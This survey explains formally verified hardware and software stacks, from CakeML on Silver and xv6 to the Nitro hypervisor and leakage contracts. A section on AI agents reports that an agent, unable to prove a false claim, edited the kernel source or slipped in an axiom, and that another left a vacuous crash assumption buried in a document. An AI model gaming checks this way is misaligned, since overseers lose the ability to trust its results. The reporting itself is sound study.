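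Matt Wilding, a CLI researcher, wrote and verified a Piton program that plays Nim, then ran it on the new chip. He reported that the chip, the Piton compiler and the program all worked the first time, although nobody had tested any of them conventionally. One small program is limited evidence about a whole processor, but few later stacks have run on a manufactured chip.

### CakeML on Silver

The CLI languages were too simple for practical use and had no input or output, and the verified compilers could not run on the verified processor. In the 2000s, the Verisoft project used a much more complex processor, which could execute instructions out of order, but relied on an unverified tool to translate the design into Verilog, a standard hardware language. *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (Lööw, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a stack that can run its own compiler, with a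 single theorem that covers the stack down to the Verilog.

CakeML is a functional programming language whose optimising compiler has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Silver is a simple 32-bit processor that the team designed for it. They wrote everything in one proof assistant, HOL, and explained the method with a program called *wc*, which counts the words in its input. Their theorem about *wc* took five steps:

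1. The specification is a relation between an input text and an output text. The team produced a CakeML program from it, largely automatically, and proved that the program terminates with an output that satisfies the relation.
2. The compiler's correctness theorem holds for every program. If the compiled code is installed properly, the machine behaves in a way that the source program allows, except that it may stop early when it runs out of memory. The team ran the compiler inside HOL, so the actual bytes of machine code appear in the theorem.
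3. "Installed properly" includes the assumption that system calls, which read input and write output, work as CakeML expects. On an ordinary computer this means trusting the operating system. Silver has none, so the team wrote the system calls in machine code and verified them against Silver's ISA.
4. They proved that the processor's Verilog design implements that ISA.
5. They combined these results and removed the intermediate descriptions.

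The fourth step has to match instructions to clock ticks, but an instruction takes a varying number of ticks because the circuit sometimes waits for memory. The processor theorem states that for every number k of instructions there is a number m of ticks after which the circuit's registers and memory match those of the ISA after k instructions. The theorem doesn't cover the ticks in between, so it wasn't enough to prove that the output stays the same forever once the program ends. The team had to add a lemma that nothing visible to software changes at any tick after the program has halted.

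The final theorem assumes that the program and its input are in memory at the start, that the input is no longer than about 5 MB, and that the memory and other hardware around the processor behave as specified. It then guarantees that the processor eventually halts and stays halted. The text written by then is the beginning of a correct output, and all of it if the program reported success. The theorem therefore rules out a processor that hangs before finishing, which could still satisfy trace inclusion.

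#### Faults at the joints

CakeML's compiler already had a published correctness theorem when the team began to connect it to Silver. While trying to prove the theorem's assumptions, they found that some of the conditions on pointer alignment contradicted one another. No machine state could satisfy them all, so the theorem, read literally, applied to no machine. The contradiction was easy to fix, but it had gone unnoticed because everyone had assumed the conditions without trying to meet them.

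The compiler's theorem allows a program to stop when it runs out of memory, and this allowance had hidden another failure. Compiled programs began by checking the memory layout, and if a check failed, they stopped as though memory had run out. The team's first programs on Silver did this because the layout and the start-up code were slightly wrong. Lööw and colleagues changed the start-up code so that it falls back on a valid default layout instead of stopping.

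They also had to strengthen the conditions on calls between CakeML code and the system calls to require that each side leave the other's memory unchanged. They report that connecting the layers took far more work than expected.

#### What it ran on

The team ran Silver on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can configure after manufacture. Sorting a file of 1,000 lines took a few seconds. The CakeML compiler also ran on Silver and had its own end-to-end theorem. It took about four hours to compile a one-line program there, compared with two or three seconds on a modern Intel processor. Silver executes one instruction at a time, without even the three-stage pipeline of CHERIoT-Ibex.

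The theorem no longer relies on an operating system or on a model of somebody else's processor. It still relies on HOL, the team's formal definition of Verilog, and the commercial tool that turned the Verilog into an FPGA configuration. It also relies on unverified logic that connects Silver to the memory chip, and on a Python script that runs under Linux on a separate Arm processor, where it loads the memory and handles text output. Lööw and colleagues chose this arrangement for convenience and suggest simpler ways to load memory and display results.

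### Systems that respond to a network

Silver's input is already in memory when the program starts, so the program cannot react to anything that arrives later. No commercial chip uses Silver's ISA. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues set out to avoid both simplifications in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (2021). Their system is a controller that switches a lightbulb on and off in response to commands arriving over Ethernet.

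They first built the controller from ordinary parts, using a commercial RISC-V microcontroller and C code compiled with GCC. They then separately replaced the hardware and software with versions defined in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. Each replacement had to work with the ordinary parts that remained, which gave some practical evidence that the formal interfaces matched real ones.

The finished controller's application, device drivers, compiler and processor form one mathematical object in Coq, with a machine-checked proof that the whole behaves correctly. Adjacent layers use the same definition of the interface between them, so the proof would have failed if their developers had understood it differently. Unlike *wc*, a controller is meant to run indefinitely, so it has no final output to compare with a specification. Its specification has to describe which sequences of incoming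 commands and outgoing signals are acceptable.

Erbsen and colleagues divided the proof so that a team can improve one component without revisiting the others. If each component's theorem refers only to its interfaces, a faster processor must be proved correct against the ISA, but the proofs of the compiler and the application remain valid. Moore had benefited from the same arrangement when he moved Piton to FM9001.

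A later project covered more complicated software but stopped at the ISA. In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (2024), Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues verified a small server that flips a stored bit when it receives an authenticated network message. Their proof covers all the software installed on the machine. They wrote and verified some parts as purely functional programs, some in a C-like language and some directly in machine code, because different proof techniques suit different tasks. They combined the results into a single Coq theorem that refers to no programming language except machine language.

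This gives the server a much smaller trusted base than the Pancake driver, whose proof relies on Viper and an unverified translator. Every tool used on the server had to produce a proof that Coq's small proof checker accepts, so an error in a tool or compiler could make a proof fail but could not make a false result pass. The machine-language model is still trusted, because no accompanying proof shows that a processor implements it.

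Other teams have left more of the chain unproved so that verified code could run on existing products. *From Rocq to Metal*, by Bergeron and Gorna (2026), presents firmware written as a function that takes the current state and an event, such as a button press, and returns a new state and a list of actions. One example runs on a Ledger Flex, a device that signs cryptocurrency transactions. The researchers proved that the example's parser never drops or reorders a byte of the transaction it reads. A program called Encore! compiles the function into bytecode, which an interpreter runs on the device.

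The compiler, the interpreter and the input and output code are unverified. A fault in any of them could change the transaction after the parser has read it correctly. Bergeron and Gorna have specified what each bytecode instruction should do and stated the theorem that would connect the bytecode to the Rocq source, but they have not proved the theorem.

### An AI-built chip

CLI and CakeML relied on teams of specialists. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026), himself a specialist in formal methods, reports that he directed a group of AI agents from application code to a submitted chip design over five weeks of evenings and weekends. The agents, based on Anthropic's Claude models, wrote the proofs and all the RTL. Hickey reviewed statements and designs but left the proofs to Lean 4's proof checker. The result includes a compiler, a small program that switches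 between tasks, and a design with a RISC-V processor and a network switch. He submitted the design in August 2026 to Tiny Tapeout, a service that manufactures many small designs on one shared chip.

Proofs checked in Lean cover much less of the circuit than the title might suggest. The design that Hickey measured had 902 flip-flops, which each store one bit. Only 288 (32%) came from artifacts checked in Lean, and the agents wrote the RTL for the other 614 directly. These figures describe where the flip-flops came from, and Hickey calls the 288 "kernel-emitted" rather than verified, meaning that a program verified in Lean generated them.

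He later submitted a revised design with 1,468 flip-flops but gives no corresponding percentage for it, because he had not repeated the measurement. A drawing of the revised layout shows that 1,443 of its 11,212 logic cells, or 13%, came from the verified generator. These cells belong to arithmetic units and the circuits that pass data to and from them. The agents directly wrote the RISC-V core, which would run the compiled programs.

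The processor proof supplies the inclusion that joins compiled code to the circuit. Hickey presents neither a theorem that the core follows its ISA nor a single theorem from a program to the chip's outputs. The compiler's proofs cover the language's control constructs, such as loops and branches. Hickey describes the stack as a "chain of custody" and names the checker used for each link. That description is fair, but the result is weaker than the theorem about *wc*.

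Some of the links rely on SAT solvers instead of Lean. An equivalence check uses a solver to search for an input on which two circuits give different outputs. Hickey used such checks to compare the Verilog with what the Lean program had generated, and to compare the final network of gates with the Verilog. The results are not Lean proofs, so a reader has to trust the checking tool and the way the links fit together. During the project, the checkers for different links disagreed twice before the agents reconciled them. A SAT check still gives more assurance than no check. Lööw and colleagues trusted the commercial tool that performs the equivalent of the second comparison, and suggested an equivalence check as one way to gain more confidence.

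Comparing agent-written RTL with the final gates guarantees only that the gates do what the RTL describes. If the agent misunderstood an instruction, the resulting error will also be in the gates.

Hickey also reports that no incorrect proof entered the project's records. A sound proof checker ensures this no matter who writes the proofs, but it does not check whether the theorems state the right properties. The agents' cross-checks caught many other kinds of error, including badly formed theorem statements and claims that went beyond what had been measured. The agents logged these errors with numbers up to 256. Both the log and the account of the project, which Hickey wrote with the agents, come from the project itself. He has published the proofs and the design, so others can rerun the checks, but doing so would not show how representative one expert's experience is. The chip does not exist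 yet, and Tiny Tapeout estimates delivery in May 2027.

### Silicon and intentions

Even a complete chain of proofs doesn't cover the physical chip. Moore distinguished what logic can model accurately from what belongs to physics, and noted that the correctness of any physical system ultimately rests on statistical assumptions about its devices. A proof about gates assumes that each gate computes its function before the next clock tick. But a manufacturing defect can leave a wire permanently at 0, a transistor can become too slow as it ages, and radiation can flip a stored bit. In each case the theorem about *wc* would still be true, but the chip could print the wrong number. Manufacturers therefore test finished chips even when they have verified the design, and designers who expect bits to flip add error-correcting codes. A proof can cover such a code if its model includes the flips, usually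 up to some maximum number at a time, but only measurements can support the assumption that no more will occur.

The specification is at the other end of the chain. For *wc*, it defines a word as whatever remains between spaces, so "well-known" counts as one word. A user who wants it to count as two will get the wrong number, even though the program has a complete proof. Anyone can read this definition and notice the difference, but the specification of a compiler or a network server is much longer, and an omission is harder to see.

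Hickey's method addresses this by having the agents supply a simpler restatement with each specification. Lean checks that the restatement follows from what the agents proved, so it cannot mislead a reader into believing something stronger than the theorem. But the restatement may be weaker, and if it leaves out a requirement, the reader cannot tell from it whether the full specification includes that requirement. Hickey therefore writes down what he wants in plain English before the agents begin. The agents question him about any gaps and contradictions they find, and his answers settle what the specification should contain.

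## How are whole kernels and hypervisors proved against a model of the machine?

The stacks that are verified down to a circuit run small programs, such as a word counter or a controller for a lightbulb. Teams that verify larger software usually assume a model of the machine and prove that the software behaves correctly on it. The model is then part of the trusted base, because no processor proof exists to expose a mistake in it.

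An operating system kernel shares a computer's processors, memory and devices among the other programs. A hypervisor does the same for virtual machines, each of which runs its own operating system as if it had a computer to itself. Both rely on page tables, which the hardware uses to translate each address into a location in physical memory. A wrong entry can give one program access to another's data, so a proof about a kernel must either model how the hardware uses these tables or assume that the translation works correctly.

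### seL4

In 2009, a team in Australia completed the first such proof for a kernel meant for practical use, seL4. It is a microkernel, which provides only the most basic services and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. The team used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C refine an abstract specification. According to Amazon Science's article *Isabelle/HOL*, the proof had about 250,000 lines when the team announced it, and the developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of the code. The team estimated that the work took about 20 person-years, including roughly nine on tools and libraries.

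The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. It also left out the caches and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small store in the processor for recently used page-table entries. When a kernel changes a page table, it must clear the old entry from the TLB, or the processor may keep using it. A model without a TLB cannot represent this failure, so the team assumed that the assembly code prevented it. The proof covered only one processor core, and the kernel kept interrupts off most of the time, so there was little concurrency to reason about.

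### A model of the whole computer

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) removed most of these assumptions for xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel that was not designed with verification in mind. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 instructions. Several cores run the kernel at once, interrupts can arrive while it is executing, and the disk controller uses DMA.

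The proof is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so the compiler is not in the trusted base, but the proof has to cover the compiler's optimisations. For example, xv6's source code finds a process's position in a table of 360-byte entries by dividing a distance by 360. The compiled code instead shifts the distance right by three bits, which divides it by 8, and multiplies the result by a number M chosen so that 45 × M equals 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps only the lowest 64 bits. If the position is n, the shifted distance is 45n, and multiplying by M gives n.

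The machine model starts from the official Sail description of RISC-V, which the CHERIoT-Ibex team also used. That description covers a single core but not the memory or devices around it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich combined eight such cores with their own models of shared memory, two serial ports, a disk controller and an interrupt controller. These all run concurrently, and their steps can interleave in the middle of an instruction. Even a simple load can involve several memory reads because the hardware first looks up the address in the page table, and another core may change the table between two of those reads.

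Cores do not always see the latest contents of memory. The model represents this with a log of all writes in order. Each core has a timestamp, which is a position in the log, and a read can return the value as of any position from the timestamp onwards. (A core always sees its own writes, and it never sees a location go back to an older value.)

When xv6 starts, for example, the first core sets up the kernel's data and then sets a variable called *started* to 1, while the other cores wait until they read that 1. Suppose the data is entry 1 in the log and the change to *started* is entry 2. A waiting core with timestamp 0 can read *started* as of position 2 and get 1, then read the data as of position 0 and get the old contents. A fence instruction between the two reads raises the core's timestamp to 2, after which it can read only the new data. Each core has a second timestamp for fetching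 instructions, because RISC-V allows the instruction cache to lag behind memory.

The power can also fail between any two steps. When it returns, the memory holds the kernel's original bytes, most registers have arbitrary values, and the disk keeps its contents. In the model, the disk writes each sector completely or not at all. To update files safely, xv6 first writes the changes to a journal on the disk, then writes a header that marks them as committed. After a crash, it applies the changes that the header lists. The header's block spans two sectors, which the disk may write in either order, but the 124 bytes that matter all fit in the first, so a crash leaves either the old header or the new one.

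### Separation logic below the level of an instruction

Operations on eight cores and several devices can interleave in too many orders to check one by one. Corral, the verifier used for secure boot, handled a similar problem by limiting the number of switches between threads. Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed a result without such a limit, so they used concurrent separation logic.

The basic statement in separation logic is a ↦ v, which means that location a holds the value v and that the current part of the proof owns a, so no other core or device can access it. If a piece of code touches only what it owns, the proof can treat it as though it ran alone.

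Cores share other data by means of locks. Suppose a lock at address l protects a counter. The proof relies on this invariant:

∃v. l ↦ v ∗ ((v = 0 ∗ P) ∨ v = 1)

The symbol ∗ means "and separately", and P stands for ownership of the counter. If l holds 0, the lock is free and P is stored in the invariant. If l holds 1, some core has taken P.

To acquire the lock, a core executes an atomic instruction that writes 1 to l and returns the old value. If the old value was 1, another core has the lock and this one must try again. If it was 0, the proof can take P out of the invariant, which still holds because l is now 1. The core can then load, increment and store the counter in three separate instructions without interference, because no other core can own the counter during that time. To release the lock, the core must return P to the invariant.

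Kaashoek and Zeldovich's framework, MachCSL, applies this idea to the hardware. A proof can own a register, the TLB or the state of a device, just as it can own a memory location. The rule for each instruction is a theorem derived from the steps in the Sail model. For the atomic instruction above, these steps include translating the instruction's address, fetching and decoding the instruction, translating the lock's address and performing the swap. Each rule also allows for an interrupt just before the instruction, after which the kernel may resume the interrupted code on a different core.

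Proofs about programs usually state what is true when a function returns. The Sail model has no functions, and its processor runs until the power goes off. The basic claim in MachCSL is therefore that the processor can safely run forever from a given state. The proof of the function that acquires a lock establishes this claim if it is safe to continue from the return address, which the caller's proof must show. Together, such proofs cover everything from the first instruction after power-on.

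The kernel must also run unverified programs safely. A separate theorem covers a core that executes arbitrary instructions without kernel privileges. At every step, the core either stays within the memory that its page table grants or enters the kernel through the proper handler. While proving this, the researchers found that an unprivileged RISC-V program can put its core to sleep. This is harmless because the next timer interrupt wakes the core, but they had to add the case to their invariant.

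The last step is an adequacy theorem, which turns the result into a statement about the machine model alone, without any separation logic. Its proof must establish every invariant from the actual bytes of the kernel and the initial disk. This exposes assumptions that no machine could satisfy, such as the contradictory alignment conditions in CakeML's compiler theorem.

### What the console may print

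The final theorem describes only what someone outside the computer can observe: the power going on and off, and the characters typed and printed on the console. If the user types *echo hello world*, the system may print "hello world" or one of a few error messages, such as one for running out of memory. In Kaashoek and Zeldovich's examples, it must not answer *echo foo* with "bar". If the user saves the word "again" in a file and restarts the computer, a search of the file must still find the word. These results also required proofs about the shell and several small programs it runs.

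The guarantee about output no longer holds after some commands. After *echo xx > /sh*, which overwrites the shell, the system may print anything, even after a restart. An unverified program running in xv6's sandbox may also print anything, including a fake prompt, until the next restart. In both cases the kernel's invariants still hold.

The theorem does not include liveness, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it. Running xv6 in an emulator shows that it does respond, but does not prove that it always will. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also have not proved that one process cannot learn another's data. Their memory model assumes that other cores see a core's writes in the order it made them, so the theorem does not apply to processors that reorder writes, which RISC-V permits.

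The trusted base consists of the Rocq proof checker and the machine model. To test the model, the researchers ran short assembly programs on the emulator QEMU, a RISC-V board and a simulated CVA6 processor, then proved in Rocq that the model could produce each result they observed. The serial port and disk tests ran only on QEMU, and Horn and colleagues had found bugs in QEMU's models of other devices.

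### Thirteen bugs

The work exposed 13 bugs. Ten were in the xv6 kernel and one was in *grep*, a file-searching program that silently stopped at any line of 1,023 bytes or more. One kernel bug was a missing fence, which let a core execute leftover instructions from an earlier process after loading a new program. Another let a program create files in a deleted directory, which could crash the kernel.

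The twelfth bug was in the official Sail model of RISC-V. When a program uses a page of memory, the hardware records this by setting a bit in the page-table entry. The Sail model wrote the entry back without checking that it was still valid. If another core had just cleared the entry to free the page, this write restored the entry, and the program could regain access to memory that the kernel had reclaimed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed the error because they could not prove their invariant about the TLB, and the model's developers agreed that it was an error. It would have stayed in the trusted base if the proof had not depended on this detail.

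The last bug was in the tool that translates the Sail model into Lean. In Sail, "A and B" skips B if A is false, but the Lean version evaluated B anyway and applied any changes it made to the machine's state. An AI agent found the bug while porting the finished proof from Rocq to Lean. The trusted base therefore also includes the translation from Sail.

### A hypervisor in commercial service

Amazon announced its Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025 and put it into service in June 2026 on cloud servers with its Graviton5 processor. The claims about it come from Amazon. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the company plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs.

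The engine is a small component that controls all access to the memory, processor state and devices of virtual machines. The rest of the hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it no longer has the privileges to access their data. It has to send requests to the engine, which checks each one before acting. Isolation therefore doesn't depend on the rest of the hypervisor being correct. A fault there could keep a customer's virtual machine from running, but it should not expose the customer's data.

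Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes an engine written in a restricted form of Rust, which leaves out features that are hard to reason about. The team used Isabelle/HOL to prove that each verified operation terminates, does what its specification prescribes, and causes no runtime errors or invalid memory accesses.

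An operation can follow its specification and still leak information if the specification allows the leak. The team therefore also proved a form of noninterference, which requires that states that look the same to an observer before a step also look the same after it. This rules out, for example, a program that sets a public register to 1 only when a private register holds 1. Two machines with the same public value but different private values look the same to an observer who sees only the public register. After the program runs, the observer may be able to tell them apart and learn the private value. The version proved for Nitro makes exceptions for information that a virtual machine is permitted to release. A separate integrity theorem shows that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of the others unchanged.

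Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines when the engine was announced. They had grown to 330,000 lines by the time it entered service. Mulligan wrote that the engine behaves as specified for "all operations", but a later conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues describes the coverage more precisely. The proofs cover the core requests for managing virtual machines, power management, some utility requests and part of the handling of memory faults. They do not yet cover the management of PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller, so customer isolation still depends partly on unverified code.

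The proofs for this commercial product assume that the Rust compiler is correct and that Graviton5 behaves according to the team's specification of its architecture. The seL4 proof, seventeen years earlier, also relied on the compiler and the processor. The team used two further tools, Iris and Verus, to verify the engine's locks and other concurrency primitives.

Amazon describes Nitro as the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud. The deployment is what's new, since in 2021 Columbia Engineering had already described SeKVM, a system built by its researchers, as the first formally verified system for cloud computing.

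### What AI agents change about the cost

Kaashoek and Zeldovich went from the first idea to the finished theorem in 102 days, including building MachCSL. AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Code wrote most of the proofs. If both researchers had worked on nothing else every day, they would have spent 204 person-days, compared with about 20 person-years for seL4. This comparison somewhat overstates the agents' contribution, because Iris, the logic on which MachCSL is built, and the Sail model of RISC-V did not exist when seL4 was verified in 2009, and the 102 days do not reflect the cost of computing. But the xv6 proof also covers several cores, interrupts inside the kernel and the compiled binary, which the 2009 seL4 proof did not. Even with generous allowances, the saving in human labour looks large, although the evidence is two experts' account of their own project.

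The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of xv6, while seL4 needed about 30 for each line of C. When agents write the proofs, length no longer measures human effort, because Rocq checks the proofs and nobody has to read them. Human authors like short commands that make Rocq search for the details, but the agents deliberately wrote out every detail in some proofs, which made them longer but faster to check.

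Agents also make it practical to maintain a proof about a binary. A small change to the source code can shift addresses and instructions throughout the compiled kernel and break proofs everywhere. After each such change, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours, doing work that few people would be willing to do.

The agents were much worse at choosing abstractions. When they verified the file system, they described every operation in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, and the specifications became too unwieldy to use. The researchers made them introduce the notions of a file, a directory and a file system tree, after which the agents finished the proofs. Several times an agent kept adding lemmas for days without getting closer to its goal, so the researchers discarded its work and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project took three attempts each.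 The researchers wrote about three times as much text in prompts as in their long paper.

Agents also tried to bypass a problem they could not solve. One could not prove that a function that allocates space for new files was correct, because a bug elsewhere in the kernel made the claim false. In one attempt, the agent changed the kernel's source code, and in another it added the missing claim as an axiom, which Rocq accepts without proof. The researchers caught the axiom only because they had set up an automatic report of every axiom the final theorem depended on.

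A more serious problem was that the theorem about crashes was vacuous, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it late in the project, when they asked an agent whether all the remaining work was complete. Rocq could not have detected the problem, since the proof was valid. In the final version, the disk keeps its contents when the power fails.

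People therefore still have to decide what to prove and judge whether the theorem means what they intended, as Hickey did for his chip. For xv6, they mainly need to examine the console theorem and the machine model, because the final statement no longer refers to the specifications of individual kernel functions. That can still be a lot to examine. According to Amazon Science, descriptions of the processor, the code and the required properties make up much of the text of the Nitro proof. Those descriptions are no easier to judge when proofs take less work to produce.

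## Can a proof cover what timing reveals?

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof does not show whether one xv6 process can learn another's data. The official RISC-V model is not enough to rule out every way of doing so, because an ISA defines what each instruction computes, but not how long it takes or what it leaves in the cache, a small, fast store for recently used memory. A processor can therefore follow its ISA and still reveal a secret through a side channel, such as its timing.

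The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, showed that a processor can leak secrets through timing without violating its ISA. A modern processor predicts which way a branch will go and runs ahead before the outcome is known. If the prediction was wrong, it undoes the effects on registers and memory but does not fully undo changes to the cache. Suppose a program checks that an index lies within an array, reads that element, and uses its value to choose the next address to read. If the index is too large but the processor predicts that the check will succeed, it may read a secret beyond the end of the array and then load a location that depends on the secret. An attacker can later work out which location it was, because reads from the cache are faster. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) states that the weakness affects all modern general-purpose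 processors.

### Comparing two runs

Suppose a program holds a secret bit k and two counters, a and b, which an attacker cannot read:

1. If k is 1, jump to step 4.
2. Add 1 to b.
3. Stop.
4. Add 1 to a.
5. Stop.

The program executes three instructions whatever k is. Suppose the processor fetches the next instruction in memory while it executes the current one. If k is 0, the three instructions finish on ticks 1, 2 and 3. If k is 1, the processor has already fetched step 2 by the time it jumps, so it discards that instruction and loses a tick. The instructions then finish on ticks 1, 3 and 4, and anyone who can see when the program stops learns k.

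A timing leak appears only when we compare two runs, so noninterference is a property of pairs of runs. If both runs start with the same public data, an observer must see the same thing in both. Amazon proved one form of noninterference for its hypervisor.

A model checker normally examines one run at a time, but noninterference compares two runs, so engineers build a larger circuit containing two copies of the design. They assume the copies start with equal public data, let the secrets differ, and add logic that compares the signals an attacker can observe. The requirement that these signals be equal on every tick is then an ordinary safety property of the larger circuit. In the example, a solver would set k to 0 in one copy and 1 in the other, and report a difference on tick 2.

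The programmer can remove the branch by adding k to a and 1 − k to b. Both runs then execute the same instructions, and they finish together if arithmetic always takes the same time. A checker can prove that they finish together by using the invariant that the registers controlling the pipeline are equal in the two copies. Doubling the circuit squares the number of possible states, but a checker that relies on such equalities doesn't have to explore them all.

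### What the processor owes and what the program owes

*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives the example of a processor that multiplies by zero faster than by other numbers, so the time taken to multiply by a secret reveals whether the secret is zero. In another example, a program uses a secret as a memory address. If the cache stores memory in blocks of 32 bytes, an attacker may learn every bit of the secret except the lowest five. Programmers can't rule out such leaks using the ISA alone, and manufacturers don't publish enough additional detail about their processors to make this possible.

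A leakage contract adds the missing information to the ISA by listing what each instruction may reveal. A common contract reveals the address of every instruction the program executes and of every memory location it reads or writes. The list of these items for a particular run is its contract trace. As Guarnieri and colleagues define it, a processor satisfies the contract if, for every program p and any two starting states s and t:

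Contract(p, s) = Contract(p, t) implies Hardware(p, s) = Hardware(p, t)

Here Hardware(p, s) is everything the attacker observes while the processor runs p from s. The caches and other hidden parts of the processor start in the same condition in both runs.

The program's separate obligation is to keep its contract trace independent of secrets. If the program meets it, two runs that differ only in their secrets have equal contract traces. If the processor also meets its obligation, the attacker's observations of those runs are equal too, which is noninterference. The processor's designers can prove their part once for all programs, and a proof about a program applies to every processor that satisfies the contract. The version of the program without the branch passes, but the version with the branch fails because its trace contains steps 1, 2 and 3 if k is 0, and steps 1, 4 and 5 if k is 1.

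Under this contract, the program in the Spectre example also passes. When the index is too large, the ISA skips both reads, so the trace contains nothing about the secret. The processor is at fault because it reveals more than the contract allows. A weaker contract also lets the processor reveal the addresses used on wrongly guessed paths. Guarnieri and colleagues proved that a model of a speculating processor satisfies this weaker contract, but the program fails under it, so the programmer has to add a barrier that stops the processor from running ahead.

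They used the same model to compare proposed hardware defences, such as delaying reads until the processor has confirmed its prediction. With these defences, ordinary bounds checks are enough to confine an untrusted program to its own memory. Cryptographic code, which has legitimate access to the secret, needs further checks or barriers.

### Proofs for real cores

*Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2023) presented the first proofs that processors satisfy leakage contracts at the register-transfer level (RTL). It assumes an attacker who can see the clock cycle in which each instruction retires, meaning that its result becomes final.

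A direct check needs two copies of the circuit and two of the ISA model. Wang and colleagues proved that the ISA copies are unnecessary if the processor is already known to follow its ISA, because a tool can then read the contract trace from the circuit as instructions retire. For Sodor, a small teaching processor, removing the ISA copies cut the checking time from 33.5 hours to less than two.

Their tool, LeaVe, begins by guessing that every register and wire has the same value in both copies. A solver refutes some of these guesses, LeaVe drops them, and the process repeats until the remaining guesses form an inductive invariant. The proof succeeds if they include the equality of the attacker's observations. For each core, the team looked for the contract that reveals least:

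| Core | What the contract reveals, besides the instructions executed | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRISCV, two stages | Nothing | 7 minutes |
| DarkRISCV, three stages | Nothing | 11 minutes |
| Sodor, two stages | Branch outcomes | 98 minutes |
| Ibex, default small version | Branch outcomes, whether a divisor is 0, whether memory accesses are aligned | 24.7 hours |
| Ibex with a simple cache | Branch outcomes, whether a divisor is 0, memory addresses | 23.3 hours |
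| Ibex with a variable-time multiplier | As for the small version, plus the numbers multiplied | 21.5 hours |

On Sodor, LeaVe found a leak in a branch whose target is the next instruction. The same instructions follow whichever way the branch goes, but Sodor always predicts that the branch will not jump and loses time if it does. On Ibex, a division takes 37 ticks, or one tick if the divisor is 0. A programmer who knows the contract can avoid both leaks.

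These results assume that no exceptions or interrupts occur and that programs use no compressed or privileged instructions. They also need a separate proof that the core follows its ISA. lowRISC has such a proof for Ibex, but the two results can be combined only if they cover the same version and configuration of the core.

Later tools have automated more of the work but have not reached commercial processors. *LeaSyn*, the tool in *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025), builds a contract for the same families of cores from a list of possible leaks, although Reineke notes that people still have to write a good list. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) extended contract proofs to a simple out-of-order processor. Reineke also describes VeloCT, which scales to BOOM, a much more complex out-of-order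 core. VeloCT identifies instructions that are safe to use on secrets, but its guarantee excludes programs that branch or access memory, even if they do so using only public data. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) covers BOOM with automatically generated tests, which can find violations but cannot prove there are none.

Commercial designs are usually secret, so outside researchers can only test the finished chips. Reineke reports that such tests uncovered several previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors. Arm and Intel now offer modes in which the timing of certain instructions does not depend on the data they process. These guarantees don't exclude timing variations caused by speculation, and nobody has yet stated them precisely as leakage contracts.

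### A leak in a capability processor

Duque Antón, Jauch and colleagues (2024), in *VeriCHERI*, checked CHERIoT-Ibex for noninterference without using an ISA specification. They let the solver choose any memory address that the attacker's capabilities do not cover, then set out to prove that the core never writes to that address, never reads from it, and never gives the attacker a capability that covers it. Since the address is arbitrary, these three properties apply to all protected memory.

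The check on writes exposed a bug. Storing a capability takes two memory accesses, and the core compared only the first with the bounds. The check on reads failed because the core could fetch an instruction from a protected address before raising an exception. Such a read is harmless if the core discards the result with no observable effect, so the team used a fourth property to compare two copies of the core that differed only in the protected data.

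This comparison found a leak that lets an attacker learn two bits of the word at any protected address. When the attacker jumps to the address, an exception stops the fetched instruction from executing, but those two bits affect how long the exception takes to clear the pipeline, which the attacker can measure. Comparing the core with its ISA would not reveal this fault, because every instruction still has the correct result. After the team changed the core to keep out illegally fetched instructions, the property held.

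The slowest check took 31 minutes, and the whole study took about two person-months. The guarantee concerns memory isolation and assumes a trustworthy operating system. It doesn't show that a program with legitimate access to a key keeps the key secret.

### Proving a whole device

That second problem matters most for hardware security modules, small devices that hold secret keys and use them for operations such as signing certificates. A fault in either the firmware or the processor can reveal a key. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) introduced Knox, a framework that compares the signals on a device's wires at every clock cycle with a specification of its commands and responses.

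Knox defines security by comparing the device with an emulator that can send commands to the specification and receive the answers, but cannot see the secrets. If the emulator can reproduce the signals on the real device's wires on every clock cycle, then those signals and their timing reveal nothing beyond the answers. Knox proved this for three complete devices, but it could not handle public-key cryptography because the step from the mathematical definition to the circuit was too large for a solver.

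Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues overcame this with Parfait, described in *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (2024). Parfait divides the proof into steps between the specification, the source program, C, assembly code and the circuit, and shows that the security guarantee holds across all of them. The proof deals with timing only at the last step, where the emulator runs a copy of the circuit with dummy data in place of the secrets. When the copy is about to commit its result, the emulator inserts the answer from the specification. If the firmware branches on a key, the real circuit and the copy take different times and the proof fails. It also fails if a compiler introduces the branch or if the processor has an instruction whose timing depends on the key.

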